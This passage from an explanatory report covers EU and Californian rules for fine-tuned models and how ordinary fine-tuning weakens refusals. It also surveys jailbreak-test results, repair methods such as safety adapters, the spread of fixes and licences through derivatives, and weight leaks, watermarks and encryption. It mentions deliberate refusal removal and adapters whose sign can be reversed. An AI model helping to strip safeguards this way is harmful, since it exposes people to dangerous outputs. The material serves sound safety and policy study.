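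Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, and may increase the risk more than extensive training on medical letters. The guidelines' general test, a significant change in systemic risk, could cover such a case. But the FAQ describes the one-third threshold as the specific condition for becoming a provider, so a fine-tuner below the threshold could reasonably think it is not a provider.

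A fine-tuner that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also has to appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too. The fine-tuner must also notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

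Hosted fine-tuning raises the question of who modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. The frontier developer keeps control of the weights, so it may count as the modifier.

A company can also become a provider without training anything. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to Tarnbrook in London and clearly forbids all distribution and use in the EU. If Tarnbrook puts the model into its assistant and sells the assistant to the Dublin hospital, Tarnbrook becomes the model's provider and would have to describe training data it has never seen. Meta's restriction on multimodal Llama 4 models probably doesn't have this effect, because it exempts end users.

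### Tools, fixes and continued access

Article 53 and Annex XII require a provider to supply only information. They do not require it to supply a guard model, repair a flaw or keep a model available. Annex XII mentions "tools", but it requires the provider only to describe those needed to integrate the model. A provider that learns of a serious limitation may have to update its documentation, which would help customers who check it again.

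The guidelines allow a developer to charge for updates and extra tools without losing the open-source exemption, as long as the model itself remains free to use. The developer would lose the exemption if it charged for a security service that the model cannot work without.

Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout the model's life. This duty could force a developer to fix a flaw, but it gives Tarnbrook no contractual right to the fix. The code lists "offering tools for other actors" as one example of a safety measure, along with others such as filtering and restricted access, so a signatory can choose different measures.

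These duties can also reduce what customers receive. If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, the code may require it to tighten the licence, withdraw the model or recall it. The Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Article 53 would not entitle Tarnbrook to a replacement if its model were withdrawn or recalled.

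One newer rule does require safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the ban extends to general-purpose image, video and audio generators that lack reasonable safeguards. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It is unclear what safeguards a developer that publishes only weights would have to build into them, because the ban applies to AI systems and the Commission's guidelines on it are still in draft.

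### Delays and enforcement

In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the wording of Article 53 unchanged. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If Tarnbrook's assistant counts as a high-risk medical device, most of Tarnbrook's own duties will start in 2028. Until then, the company will have fewer legal duties to cite when it asks a developer for information. The Act's separate rules on high-risk supply chains may require more from model suppliers once they apply.

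Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, so Tarnbrook may have to wait for the model's documentation.

The Commission gained the power to fine model providers on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports more than thirty recipients. Some requests concerned safety and security, while others went to companies that had not published a training summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.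 As Mondaq describes them, neither group of requests focused on what providers tell downstream companies. However, Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office now expects providers to have drafted the necessary documentation.

Downstream companies can also prompt an investigation. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them report a provider that withholds required information. Complainants must identify themselves to the Commission, which promises confidentiality. That promise may not reassure a small company whose complaint describes its exchange with a supplier, especially if the supplier can end the contract on 30 days' notice.

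### California's frontier AI law

As enacted, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. When they release such a model, they must publish its intended uses, its types of output and any general restrictions on its use. They must also offer a way to contact them, but the law sets no deadline for answering a downstream company's questions.

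Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results. Tarnbrook might learn more about these risks from a Californian report than from the EU's minimum list. But the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or damage above $1 billion, so developers need not report how often the model leaves out a drug allergy.

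## What happens to safety measures when a model is fine-tuned and passed on?

The information that a developer must by law give Tarnbrook describes the model as released. When Tarnbrook trains the model on discharge letters, the weights change, and the model may stop refusing some requests it used to refuse. Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, but a company that only wants better letters can also remove them by accident.

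Researchers have known for several years that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on the problem by Qi and colleagues, whose title includes the words "even when users do not intend to".

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Tarnbrook's examples are all letters, so the fine-tuning measures only how well the model writes letters. A change to the weights that improves the letters might also make the model more willing to explain how to poison someone, and the training wouldn't correct this because none of the examples tests for it.

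Refusals also seem to be unusually fragile, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A language model writes roughly a word at a time and builds on what it has already written, so it will usually refuse after starting with "I can't help with that" and help after starting with "Here are the steps". Each of Tarnbrook's sample letters starts by doing what the prompt asks, so several thousand of them may teach the model to start its other answers that way too.

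Refusals also appear to depend on a small share of the weights, so a small change to those weights can weaken refusals considerably. Because a model learns from far more text in its original training than in its safety training, further training can quickly move it back towards its earlier behaviour.

The choice of examples also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes work by He and colleagues, who searched ordinary training data for harmless examples that a model processes much like harmful ones. Fine-tuning on those examples weakened the model's safety. Screening like Microsoft's would not catch them, because nothing in them looks harmful.

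### How much safety models lose

The cleanest evidence comes from researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves, because they know that nothing else changed. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open-weight models on four harmless tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic and judging whether a review is positive, using 9,000 examples per run. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, rose by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

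The effect of fine-tuning on safety varied a lot between models and tasks. After training on reviews, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 56.4% of the requests in one test set, up from 38.1%. GLM-4-9B, an older model from the developer now called Z.AI, became slightly safer on all three test sets after training on news topics.

*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten safety-trained models and one derivative of each that other people had fine-tuned, sending every model 1,000 jailbreak prompts.

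| Purpose of the fine-tune | Original model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian language | Llama 3.2 1B | 40.5% | 32.1% |
| Medical consultation | Llama 3.2 3B | 54.2% | 64.7% |
| Financial reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Role play | Qwen2.5 14B | 58.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning and science, in Chinese | Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 58.0% |
| Clinical medicine | Phi-4 | 25.2% | 39.9% |
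| Japanese language | Gemma 2B | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| Korean language | Gemma 7B | 34.0% | 38.6% |
| Programming | Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Maths | Qwen3 14B | 50.9% | 61.1% |
| Average | | 44.5% | 53.8% |

The average rise is 9.3 points, or 6.8 points without the Phi-4-mini derivative. Both medical models got worse by more than the average, which is a bad sign for Tarnbrook, although two models are too few to prove much.

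The ten derivatives look hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among all fine-tuned models. The percentages also depend on which model grades the answers. The researchers used Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, which put average attack success for the ten original models at 44.5%. When they regraded those models with Llama Guard 3, the average was 17.0%. They didn't regrade the fine-tuned models, so the size of the rise after fine-tuning is based on Qwen3Guard's grades alone.

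Han and Takahashi (2026) chose the models for *Safety Direction Adapter* from about 2,700 derivatives of four small models on Hugging Face. They cut the list by keyword, used a language model to score how well each remaining model card documented the task, method, data and safety, and then chose by hand from the top scorers. The sample therefore favours well-documented models. It also includes a few that somebody had deliberately made unsafe.

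The main results cover eight relatives of Llama 3.2 1B and four of Qwen3 1.7B. On a safety scale from 0 to 100, the Llama group scored on average 4.9 points lower than Meta's instruction-tuned original. But the lowest-scoring of the eight is Meta's raw model from before instruction training, not a fine-tune of that original. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and individual results range from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. The gain is probably real, because the model that improved, a Russian-language one, seems to be the same model that became safer in tests by Behrouzi and colleagues.

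The four Qwen derivatives were 0.7 points safer than the original on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 18.5. All four also refused more harmless requests than the original did. The model with the largest safety gain scored 29.7 points worse on the test of harmless requests, so a hospital would probably not consider it an improvement.

Han and Takahashi also tested larger models. Four derivatives of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were on average 1.4 points safer than the original, and four derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model were 2.3 points less safe. These differences are too small to mean much, because the three AI judges that graded the answers all agreed on only 22.4% of the answers.

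These studies suggest that ordinary fine-tuning usually weakens a model's safety measures modestly, occasionally a lot, and sometimes not at all. There doesn't seem to be a shortcut for finding out which has happened, so Tarnbrook would have to test its own model. Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the pattern of internal activity associated with refusals, but this shift was only weakly related to how much less safe a model had become. A model's stated purpose and the safety notes on its model card were also poor guides.

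### How repair works

If the tests go badly, Tarnbrook could put the model through safety training again. This is expensive and may undo some of what the model learned about letters, and Tarnbrook would have to repeat it after every new round of fine-tuning. Researchers have developed cheaper ways to restore the safety measures, most of which reuse work done once on the original model.

Wang and colleagues deliberately weaken the refusals of a copy of a safe model. They then train a safety adapter, a small set of corrections to the weights, to make the copy answer like the safe model again. They keep the corrections only in the layers that react most strongly to harmful text. The same adapter fits any fine-tuned model of that family after a short adjustment, which sets one number per layer to control how strongly the corrections apply.

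Han and Takahashi make an adapter without any training. They run the safe original on harmful and harmless prompts, record the internal activity for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction, *v*, that roughly represents "this request is harmful". They then replace selected weight matrices *W* with

*W* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

This multiplies the part of the matrix's output along *v* by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the small models, that part grows by 20% at each patched matrix. Extracting the direction for a small model takes a minute or two on one processor.

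**Neuron-selective tuning.** Behrouzi and colleagues look for the units, or neurons, that respond much more to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They group neurons that respond alike and train one shared correction for each group, leaving the rest of the model fixed. The training data pairs harmful requests with refusals and harmless questions with helpful answers. On average they train 0.4 million numbers, compared with 7.6 billion for retraining the whole model. To repair a fine-tuned model, they reuse the original model's list of neurons and retrain only the corrections.

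**Transferred safety vectors.** *ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a safe model on harmful examples and records how its weights change. It reverses that change to get a "safety vector" and adds this to the fine-tuned model, using less of it in layers where it would interfere with what the model learned in fine-tuning.

| Method | What the repairer must have | What it restores | Cost in ability |
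|---|---|---|---|
| Trained adapter (Wang and colleagues) | Safe model of the same family; harmful and harmless examples; a few examples for adjustment | Attack success down 11.5 points on average | Accuracy on the four tasks nearly unchanged |
| Untrained adapter (Han and Takahashi) | Safe original; thousands of sorted prompts | Safety score up 8.5 points on Llama 1B derivatives, 5.6 on Qwen 27B derivatives | No loss of general ability at 1B, 2.5 points at 27B; more refusals of harmless requests at both sizes |
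| Neuron-selective tuning (Behrouzi and colleagues) | Safe original; about 20,000 training examples | Attack success from 53.8% to 0.8% | 0.9 to 4.9 points on three general tests |
| Safety vector (Wu and colleagues) | Safe model of the same architecture; the original pre-trained model; harmful examples | Unsafe answers from 8.3% to 0.2% for a medical model, 80.2% to 1.9% for a coding model | None for the medical model; 3.0 points for the coding model |

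All four methods require access to the fine-tuned model's weights, so a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service could not apply them. They do not, at least in principle, require the fine-tuner's training data, so an outside auditor could repair a model even if the fine-tuner were no longer available.

After neuron-selective tuning, the ten repaired models gave far fewer harmful answers than the originals had before anyone fine-tuned them, possibly because the repair makes a model too cautious. In a check for this, the models refused only 0.9% of 500 harmless questions. But these questions came from the same collection of reasoning problems that supplied the harmless training examples, and few of them are likely to look dangerous. A poison centre's questions about lethal doses would be a harder test. The general ability tests also seem to have used the original models, so it is unclear whether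 a repaired medical model would still be as good at medicine.

On harder tests, safety measures do make some models overly cautious. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, added trained safety components to several models and tested them on harmless questions that look harmful. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 96.4% to 82.0%, although a Llama model's score barely moved. Han and Takahashi found that their adapter made the 27-billion-weight Qwen derivatives 7.6 points worse at accepting harmless requests, a bigger loss than their gain in safety. Three of the eight small Llama models were worse overall with the adapter.

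Repairs also transfer unevenly. With the safety vector, a Mistral-based model still answered 15.0% of harmful requests unsafely, down from 64.8%. The trained adapter cut attack success by 17 to 26 percentage points on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but by only 3 to 8 points on Llama 3 8B.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer supplies such a repair with its models. The methods described here come from universities, Japan's national communications research institute and the Chinese technology company Ant Group. Ant Group and Nanyang Technological University published the code for their safety vectors. Frontier developers give away guard models, but these only check text and don't repair the damaged weights.

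A developer would be well placed to supply an adapter, since it has the original safe model and the data from its own safety training. One adapter could serve thousands of derivatives. But Han and Takahashi warn that someone could reverse the sign of their adapter to weaken refusals, so they plan to release their adapters in stages. This objection is weaker where attackers can already remove refusals by other means.

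### Where a fix stops

Fine-tuned models are often modified again to make new models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, spanning five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, 5 by fine-tuning and 13 by compression. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two steps away from an original.

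Suppose a developer trains a base model, which can only continue text, and then an instruction-tuned version, which answers questions and refuses harmful ones. A medical software company fine-tunes the instruction-tuned version on clinical writing. A volunteer then compresses the company's model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so it runs on a cheaper machine. Tarnbrook downloads the compressed copy.

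In June the developer discovers that a certain phrasing gets the instruction-tuned model to give detailed advice on poisoning. It retrains the model and uploads a corrected version. Anyone who downloads that version gets the fix, but the medical company's model still contains the old weights. To get the fix, the company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the corrected version, or try adding the difference between the old and new weights to its own model, much as a repairer adds a safety vector. Either way, it would have to test the result. The volunteer would then have to compress the new model, and Tarnbrook would have to notice the new copy, test it and install it.

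A fix reaches the hospital only if the company, the volunteer and Tarnbrook all act on it. If each acts on half of the fixes that reach them, one fix in eight gets to the hospital. A correction to the base model needs an additional step, because the developer has to repeat the instruction training before anybody else can start.

Each step can also introduce new problems. Pruning, a form of compression that deletes weights, can weaken a model's safety training, according to research that Han and Takahashi review. So even if the medical company repairs its model, the compressed copy needs its own test.

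Nobody in this chain has a duty to warn the next person, and often nobody would be able to. Hugging Face links a derivative to its parent model through a label that the derivative's uploader fills in. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 29.6% of the 1.9 million models on the site in August 2025 declared a base model. Some of the others are original models with no parent, but many are probably derivatives whose uploaders didn't declare one. Where the label exists, the developer can use it to find the medical company's page and perhaps the volunteer's, but not Tarnbrook, which has only downloaded a file.

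Even a developer's own copies of a model can differ. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) describes models whose files on GitHub and Hugging Face are updated at different times or independently. A company that watches only one site could miss a correction.

On a closed service, the developer can update a filter on its own servers, and the new version will check every customer's next request, including requests to fine-tuned models that use the filter. A mistake in the update would affect customers just as quickly.

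Changes to the weights are harder to pass on, even on a closed service. A hosted fine-tune is built on a specific base model, so somebody has to train it again on the corrected one. The provider can do this if it has kept the customer's training examples, as Google's 2024 terms allow. OpenAI's self-serve customers will no longer be able to retrain once the company stops accepting new training jobs in January 2027. But the provider knows which customers have a tuned version of the faulty model and can write to them or switch that version off.

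### What derivatives inherit in practice

Researchers have measured whether licences are passed on with models much better than whether safeguards are, because licences can be checked in public files. Jewitt and colleagues examined 4,077 models on Hugging Face labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause. These permissive licences require anyone who passes on the model to include certain texts, but only 4.2% of the models came with the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the software applications in the study. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Only 7 of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers had both.

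The difference probably arises because GitHub projects conventionally keep the licence in its own file, while Hugging Face lets an uploader pick a licence as a label on the model card. An "MIT" label shows which licence the publisher intended but doesn't include the text that users are supposed to pass on.

Applications usually drop a model's copyright notice, even when the model comes with complete paperwork. Jewitt and colleagues checked 2,104 cases in which an application used such a model, and the application kept the notice in 121 of them, or 5.75%. These figures cover only models that list their training data and that public software uses. The study didn't measure whether notices pass from an original model to its fine-tunes.

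Licences also change as models are passed on. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licences differed in 14.98% of them. The child's terms were usually looser in these cases. For example, derivatives that dropped Google's older Gemma terms most often listed Apache 2.0 or MIT instead.

A fine-tuner normally can't cancel Google's conditions by labelling a Gemma derivative with a different licence. But if Tarnbrook downloaded a derivative marked "Apache 2.0", it might never learn about Google's use restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that fine-tuners relabel models because their preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness could also explain much of the relabelling.

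The biggest losses of licence terms seem to occur when a model is built into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases, a permissive licence on the project replaced stricter terms on the model. Projects kept AI-specific licences, which often forbid harmful uses, as their own licence in only 0.4% of cases.

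The problem is smaller than the 0.4% figure suggests. A project can put its own code under the MIT licence and include the model's terms separately, which is often all that the model's licence requires. Many projects also contain only code that downloads the model, not the weights. But someone who reads only the project's licence won't learn that the model's terms forbid certain uses.

Laufer and colleagues found that documentation also shrinks. A derivative model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards that are labeled as automatically generated. The study of 500 model cards found that even the most popular models often have thin safety documentation, so little may be left after two or three generations. A warning about drug doses on the original model's card could easily be missing from the card for the copy that Tarnbrook downloads.

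The number of deployers that run a guard model is much harder to estimate. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data was a detector of explicit images, which suggests that many people use separate safety filters. But one company can download a file thousands of times, and a download doesn't show whether the filter is running in a finished product. Deployers have little reason to publish whether they run one.

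It is also unclear how much retesting happens after fine-tuning. If a model card has no safety results, the fine-tuner may have run no tests or may have kept the results private. Researchers could survey fine-tuners about what they tested, which version they tested, and whether they repeated the tests after compressing the model.

Public code records when a project switches from one model to another, so researchers can use it to study how quickly companies adopt new versions. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026) examines how the reuse of models in software changes over time. But code history doesn't show when a hospital replaced the weights on a private server, and a project may switch models for reasons unrelated to safety. To measure the delay in adopting safety fixes, researchers would need to know when a developer published a particular fix and when each deployer installed it.

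## Can a developer control copies of its weights?

A developer that corrects a model can't correct the copies other people hold. It may want to prevent copying, detect copies, stop people from using them or change how they behave, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a developer might prove that a rival's product contains its model and still be unable to switch the product off.

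A developer's control over a copy also depends on how others obtained it. The table compares a public download such as gpt-oss, a private licence under which only Tarnbrook receives the file, and a leak of a file the developer did not mean to release.

| | Public download | Private licence to one customer | Leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a copy | Impossible, since release means copying | Partly possible, with access controls and encrypted weights | Too late for this file |
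| Detecting a copy | Possible if the copy is public or answers outsiders' prompts | Easier, because the developer knows the holder and can demand its logs | As for a public download; a hidden mark may show whose copy leaked |
| Stopping its use | Websites can remove the file, but private copies keep running | The developer can end the contract and withhold decryption keys | As for a public download, plus possible trade secret claims |
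| Changing it | The developer can only offer a new version | The contract can require the customer to install updates | The developer can't make anyone install an update |

A developer can do little after its weights leak, as Meta found with the first Llama model. In February 2023 Meta offered the model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies but eventually gave up as the model spread and people contested the notices, as Henderson and Lemley (2024) recount in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Under the US law Meta used, a website normally removes material when a copyright owner complains, but if the uploader objects, the owner generally has to sue to keep it down. In such a lawsuit, Meta would have had to show that it owned a copyright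 in the weights, which is doubtful.

### The legal argument against enforcement

**Copyright may not cover weights.** US copyright protects what a human author creates, and Henderson and Lemley argue that nobody writes the numbers in a model. Engineers choose the data and the training method, and an algorithm sets billions of values. The US Copyright Office compares a prompt for an AI system to instructions given to a commissioned artist, which don't make the customer the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think that choosing training data is at least as far removed from the final weights as a prompt is from the picture it produces. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a file of weights may count as one.

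Courts protect compiled software, which also looks like a meaningless string of numbers, but Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because they have no human-written source code. A claim to copyright in the developer's selection of training data would also be weak, because US law has no separate right in databases and collecting everything available on the internet is not very creative. Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the model, but users can replace that software.

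The Linux Foundation's Michael Dolan, who submitted the OpenMDW licence for approval, similarly told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". Chae and colleagues also think copyright is unlikely to cover weights, but note there is no settled precedent.

If copyright doesn't protect weights, people don't need a licence to copy them, and the licence's terms can bind only as a contract. Even if copyright does protect weights, a court might treat some restrictions as merely contractual promises. The developer could then sue for breach of contract but not for copyright infringement.

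**A use policy binds only people who agreed to it.** Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the terms, and US courts usually enforce such agreements. But people often re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a website that offered Stable Diffusion with no terms anywhere on the page, so people who used the model there hadn't agreed to any.

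**A permissive licence may override the policy.** Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. If Alibaba sued a company for a use that the policy forbids, the company could answer that the licence allows it.

**A contract binds only the parties who agree to it.** Suppose a company signs a private licence and one of its technicians posts the weights online. The developer has a contract claim against the company, but not against a student who finds the file. Responsible-AI licences are meant to close this gap by requiring anyone who shares the model to pass on the same restrictions. This works only if everyone complies, and fine-tuners often relabel models with looser licences.

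US courts have faced a similar problem with websites. In January 2024 a federal court in California rejected Meta's claim that the data company Bright Data had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram by collecting public information from them. Bright Data could see that information without logging in, so the terms for account holders didn't cover collecting it.

Parts of a contract may be unenforceable even against a company that agreed to it, because federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. In 1996 a federal appeals court held that this rule usually doesn't apply to contract claims, and many courts still follow that decision. Henderson and Lemley see other appeals courts moving in the opposite direction, especially where a contract tries to create a right over something that copyright doesn't protect.

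They expect courts to be least likely to enforce bans on building competing models. In an earlier software case, a court held that a company had misused its copyright by forbidding a licensee to compete with it for 99 years. Courts are more likely to enforce bans on harmful uses.

### What developers can still enforce

These legal doubts matter least when the developer knows who it is dealing with. Unlike the student with a leaked file, a cloud company that wants to sell access to Kimi K3 has a public address and money to lose, and will probably want Moonshot's next model too. These are good reasons to sign Moonshot's agreement, even if the company's lawyers think nobody owns the weights.

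Trade secret law can reach people who never signed a contract. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A private licence can meet this requirement through confidentiality terms and restricted access. Someone who steals the information, or knowingly uses stolen information, can be liable. After a leak, the developer might have a claim against the leaker and against a company that knowingly built a product on the leaked weights.

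Trade secret law doesn't protect weights that a developer has released for public download, because the developer has disclosed them. Leaked weights can also lose protection once so many people have them that they are no longer secret, so the developer has to act quickly, while only a few websites or companies have them.

Hosting platforms can act without waiting for a court. Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms remove or delist models repeatedly linked to misuse, and require people to acknowledge safety information before downloading. Delisting makes a model harder to find and can break software that downloads the weights during installation. File-sharing networks are harder to police because users pass the weights directly to each other.

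Public authorities can act against harmful uses without relying on the model's licence. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices. Henderson and Lemley favour this approach and think legislators should decide which uses of AI to forbid, partly because private terms can scare off honest researchers and restrict competition.

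California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, obliges developers of certain AI systems that generate content to require in their licences that licensees keep a feature that can label the output as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statutory backing avoids some of the doubts about contracts, but the developer still has to find out that the feature has been disabled.

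Developers have rarely tested their terms in court. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that they knew of no developer that had sought money or a court order for breach of its model terms. They thought Stable Diffusion offered perfect test cases, because its terms appear to forbid non-consensual sexual images and many people had used it to make them. Developers of closed models have banned accounts, as OpenAI did when a developer built an imitation of the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips.

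The terms may be enforceable despite the lack of lawsuits. A developer might not sue because a case would cost too much or the user couldn't pay damages. Suing also risks a ruling that copyright doesn't protect weights, which would weaken the developer's position against everyone else who holds a copy.

### Fingerprints, encryption and licence checks

A developer that wants to enforce its terms may first have to show that a disputed model was derived from its own. If it has both models' weights, it can compare them. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights are much closer to its parent's than to those of a separately trained model, and the pattern of similarities can be used to identify the parent.

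Someone can disguise a copy by rearranging the model's internal units and adjusting the connections to match, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers. A careful comparison of the weights can account for this. Heavy retraining is harder to account for, and the developer can't make the comparison at all without access to the suspect file.

A developer can check for a hidden watermark through an ordinary chat window. Before release, the developer trains the model to give unusual replies to a set of secret prompts. Later, the developer sends those prompts to the suspect product and counts how many get the expected reply.

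Suppose there are 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model would give the expected reply to each of them 1% of the time. Further training by the copier wipes out 15 of the 20 replies, so the product gives only five. If the chances are independent, an unrelated model would give five or more about once in 730,000 tests:

C(20, 5) × 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 1.3 in a million, plus a little for six or more

The developer could build different secret replies into each customer's copy, which would let it trace a leaked file to the customer it came from. But two customers who compared their copies might find these replies. Someone who copies the model can also train the replies away or filter out strange prompts, and each time the developer tests a product for the replies, it risks revealing the secret prompts to whoever runs the product.

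Even a perfect match proves only where a model came from, and it doesn't stop anyone from running the model. It also doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, because a company may lawfully build a product on gpt-oss without saying so.

Some watermarks mark a model's outputs instead, usually by making certain word choices slightly more common. They help identify text the model wrote. Users of an open-weight model can often turn this kind of watermark off, because they control the software that picks each word.

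**Encrypted weights on secure hardware** are harder to copy. If the developer privately licensed a model to Tarnbrook, which runs its assistant on its hospital customers' servers, the arrangement could work like this.

1. The developer encrypts the file of weights, and Tarnbrook installs it on a hospital's server.
2. The server's processor sets aside protected memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. It sends the developer a signed report of which software is running there.
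3. If the report matches the approved software, the developer sends a decryption key directly to the protected memory.
4. The model runs there, and only its answers come out.

A technician who copied the disk would get a useless encrypted file. The developer could also shut the model off by making the keys expire and refusing to renew them. But an attacker might exploit a flaw in the processor or the approved software, and a customer could still use the model's answers to train another model.

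An off switch would also worry Tarnbrook's customers, because a failed internet connection could stop the assistant during a night shift. Tarnbrook would want keys that work offline for a few weeks, but a thief who took the whole server could also use the model for that long. On a permanently disconnected network like the one Google supplies, the customer would have to bring in new keys by hand.

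None of this suits a public download, because if everyone is entitled to the key and can run the model with any software, someone can save the decrypted file.

A licence check is simpler. Before running the model, the program checks with the developer's server that the customer has a valid licence. This works only if customers have to use that program. Henderson and Lemley note that many programs can load the same released weights, so anyone blocked by one could use another. Encrypting the weights and running them on secure hardware makes the check much harder to avoid.

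### Safeguards before release

A developer can't update other people's copies of an open-weight model, so the model's safeguards have to be in place before release, and some people will try to remove them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss with its refusals removed appeared within about two months of its release. The developer therefore has to ask how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.

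Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks as a test and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that each release raises the baseline for this comparison, so a series of developers could each make a small, acceptable increase in danger that adds up to a large one.

#### Removing dangerous material from training

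Refusal training teaches a model not to use an ability. A developer can also try to keep the model from gaining the ability by leaving the relevant material out of its training data, so that less of the ability is available to a fine-tuner who removes the refusals.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of one of its models. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's main training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Before releasing the weights, it removed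 the security material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models.

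| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Writing an exploit takes a lot of ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The scores don't measure how much extra training would restore the missing skill. A fine-tuner with a collection of security exercises might restore it fairly easily.

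Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the frontier of hacking ability with open weights, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It also said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, reducing K3.1 Pro's hacking ability kept it below DeepSeek's open model, which the unreduced version would have beaten. That is a real benefit, but Moonshot's aim has the weakness that Özcan and colleagues identified in OpenAI's standard. As the best models improve, a developer can release much more dangerous weights and still stay behind the frontier.

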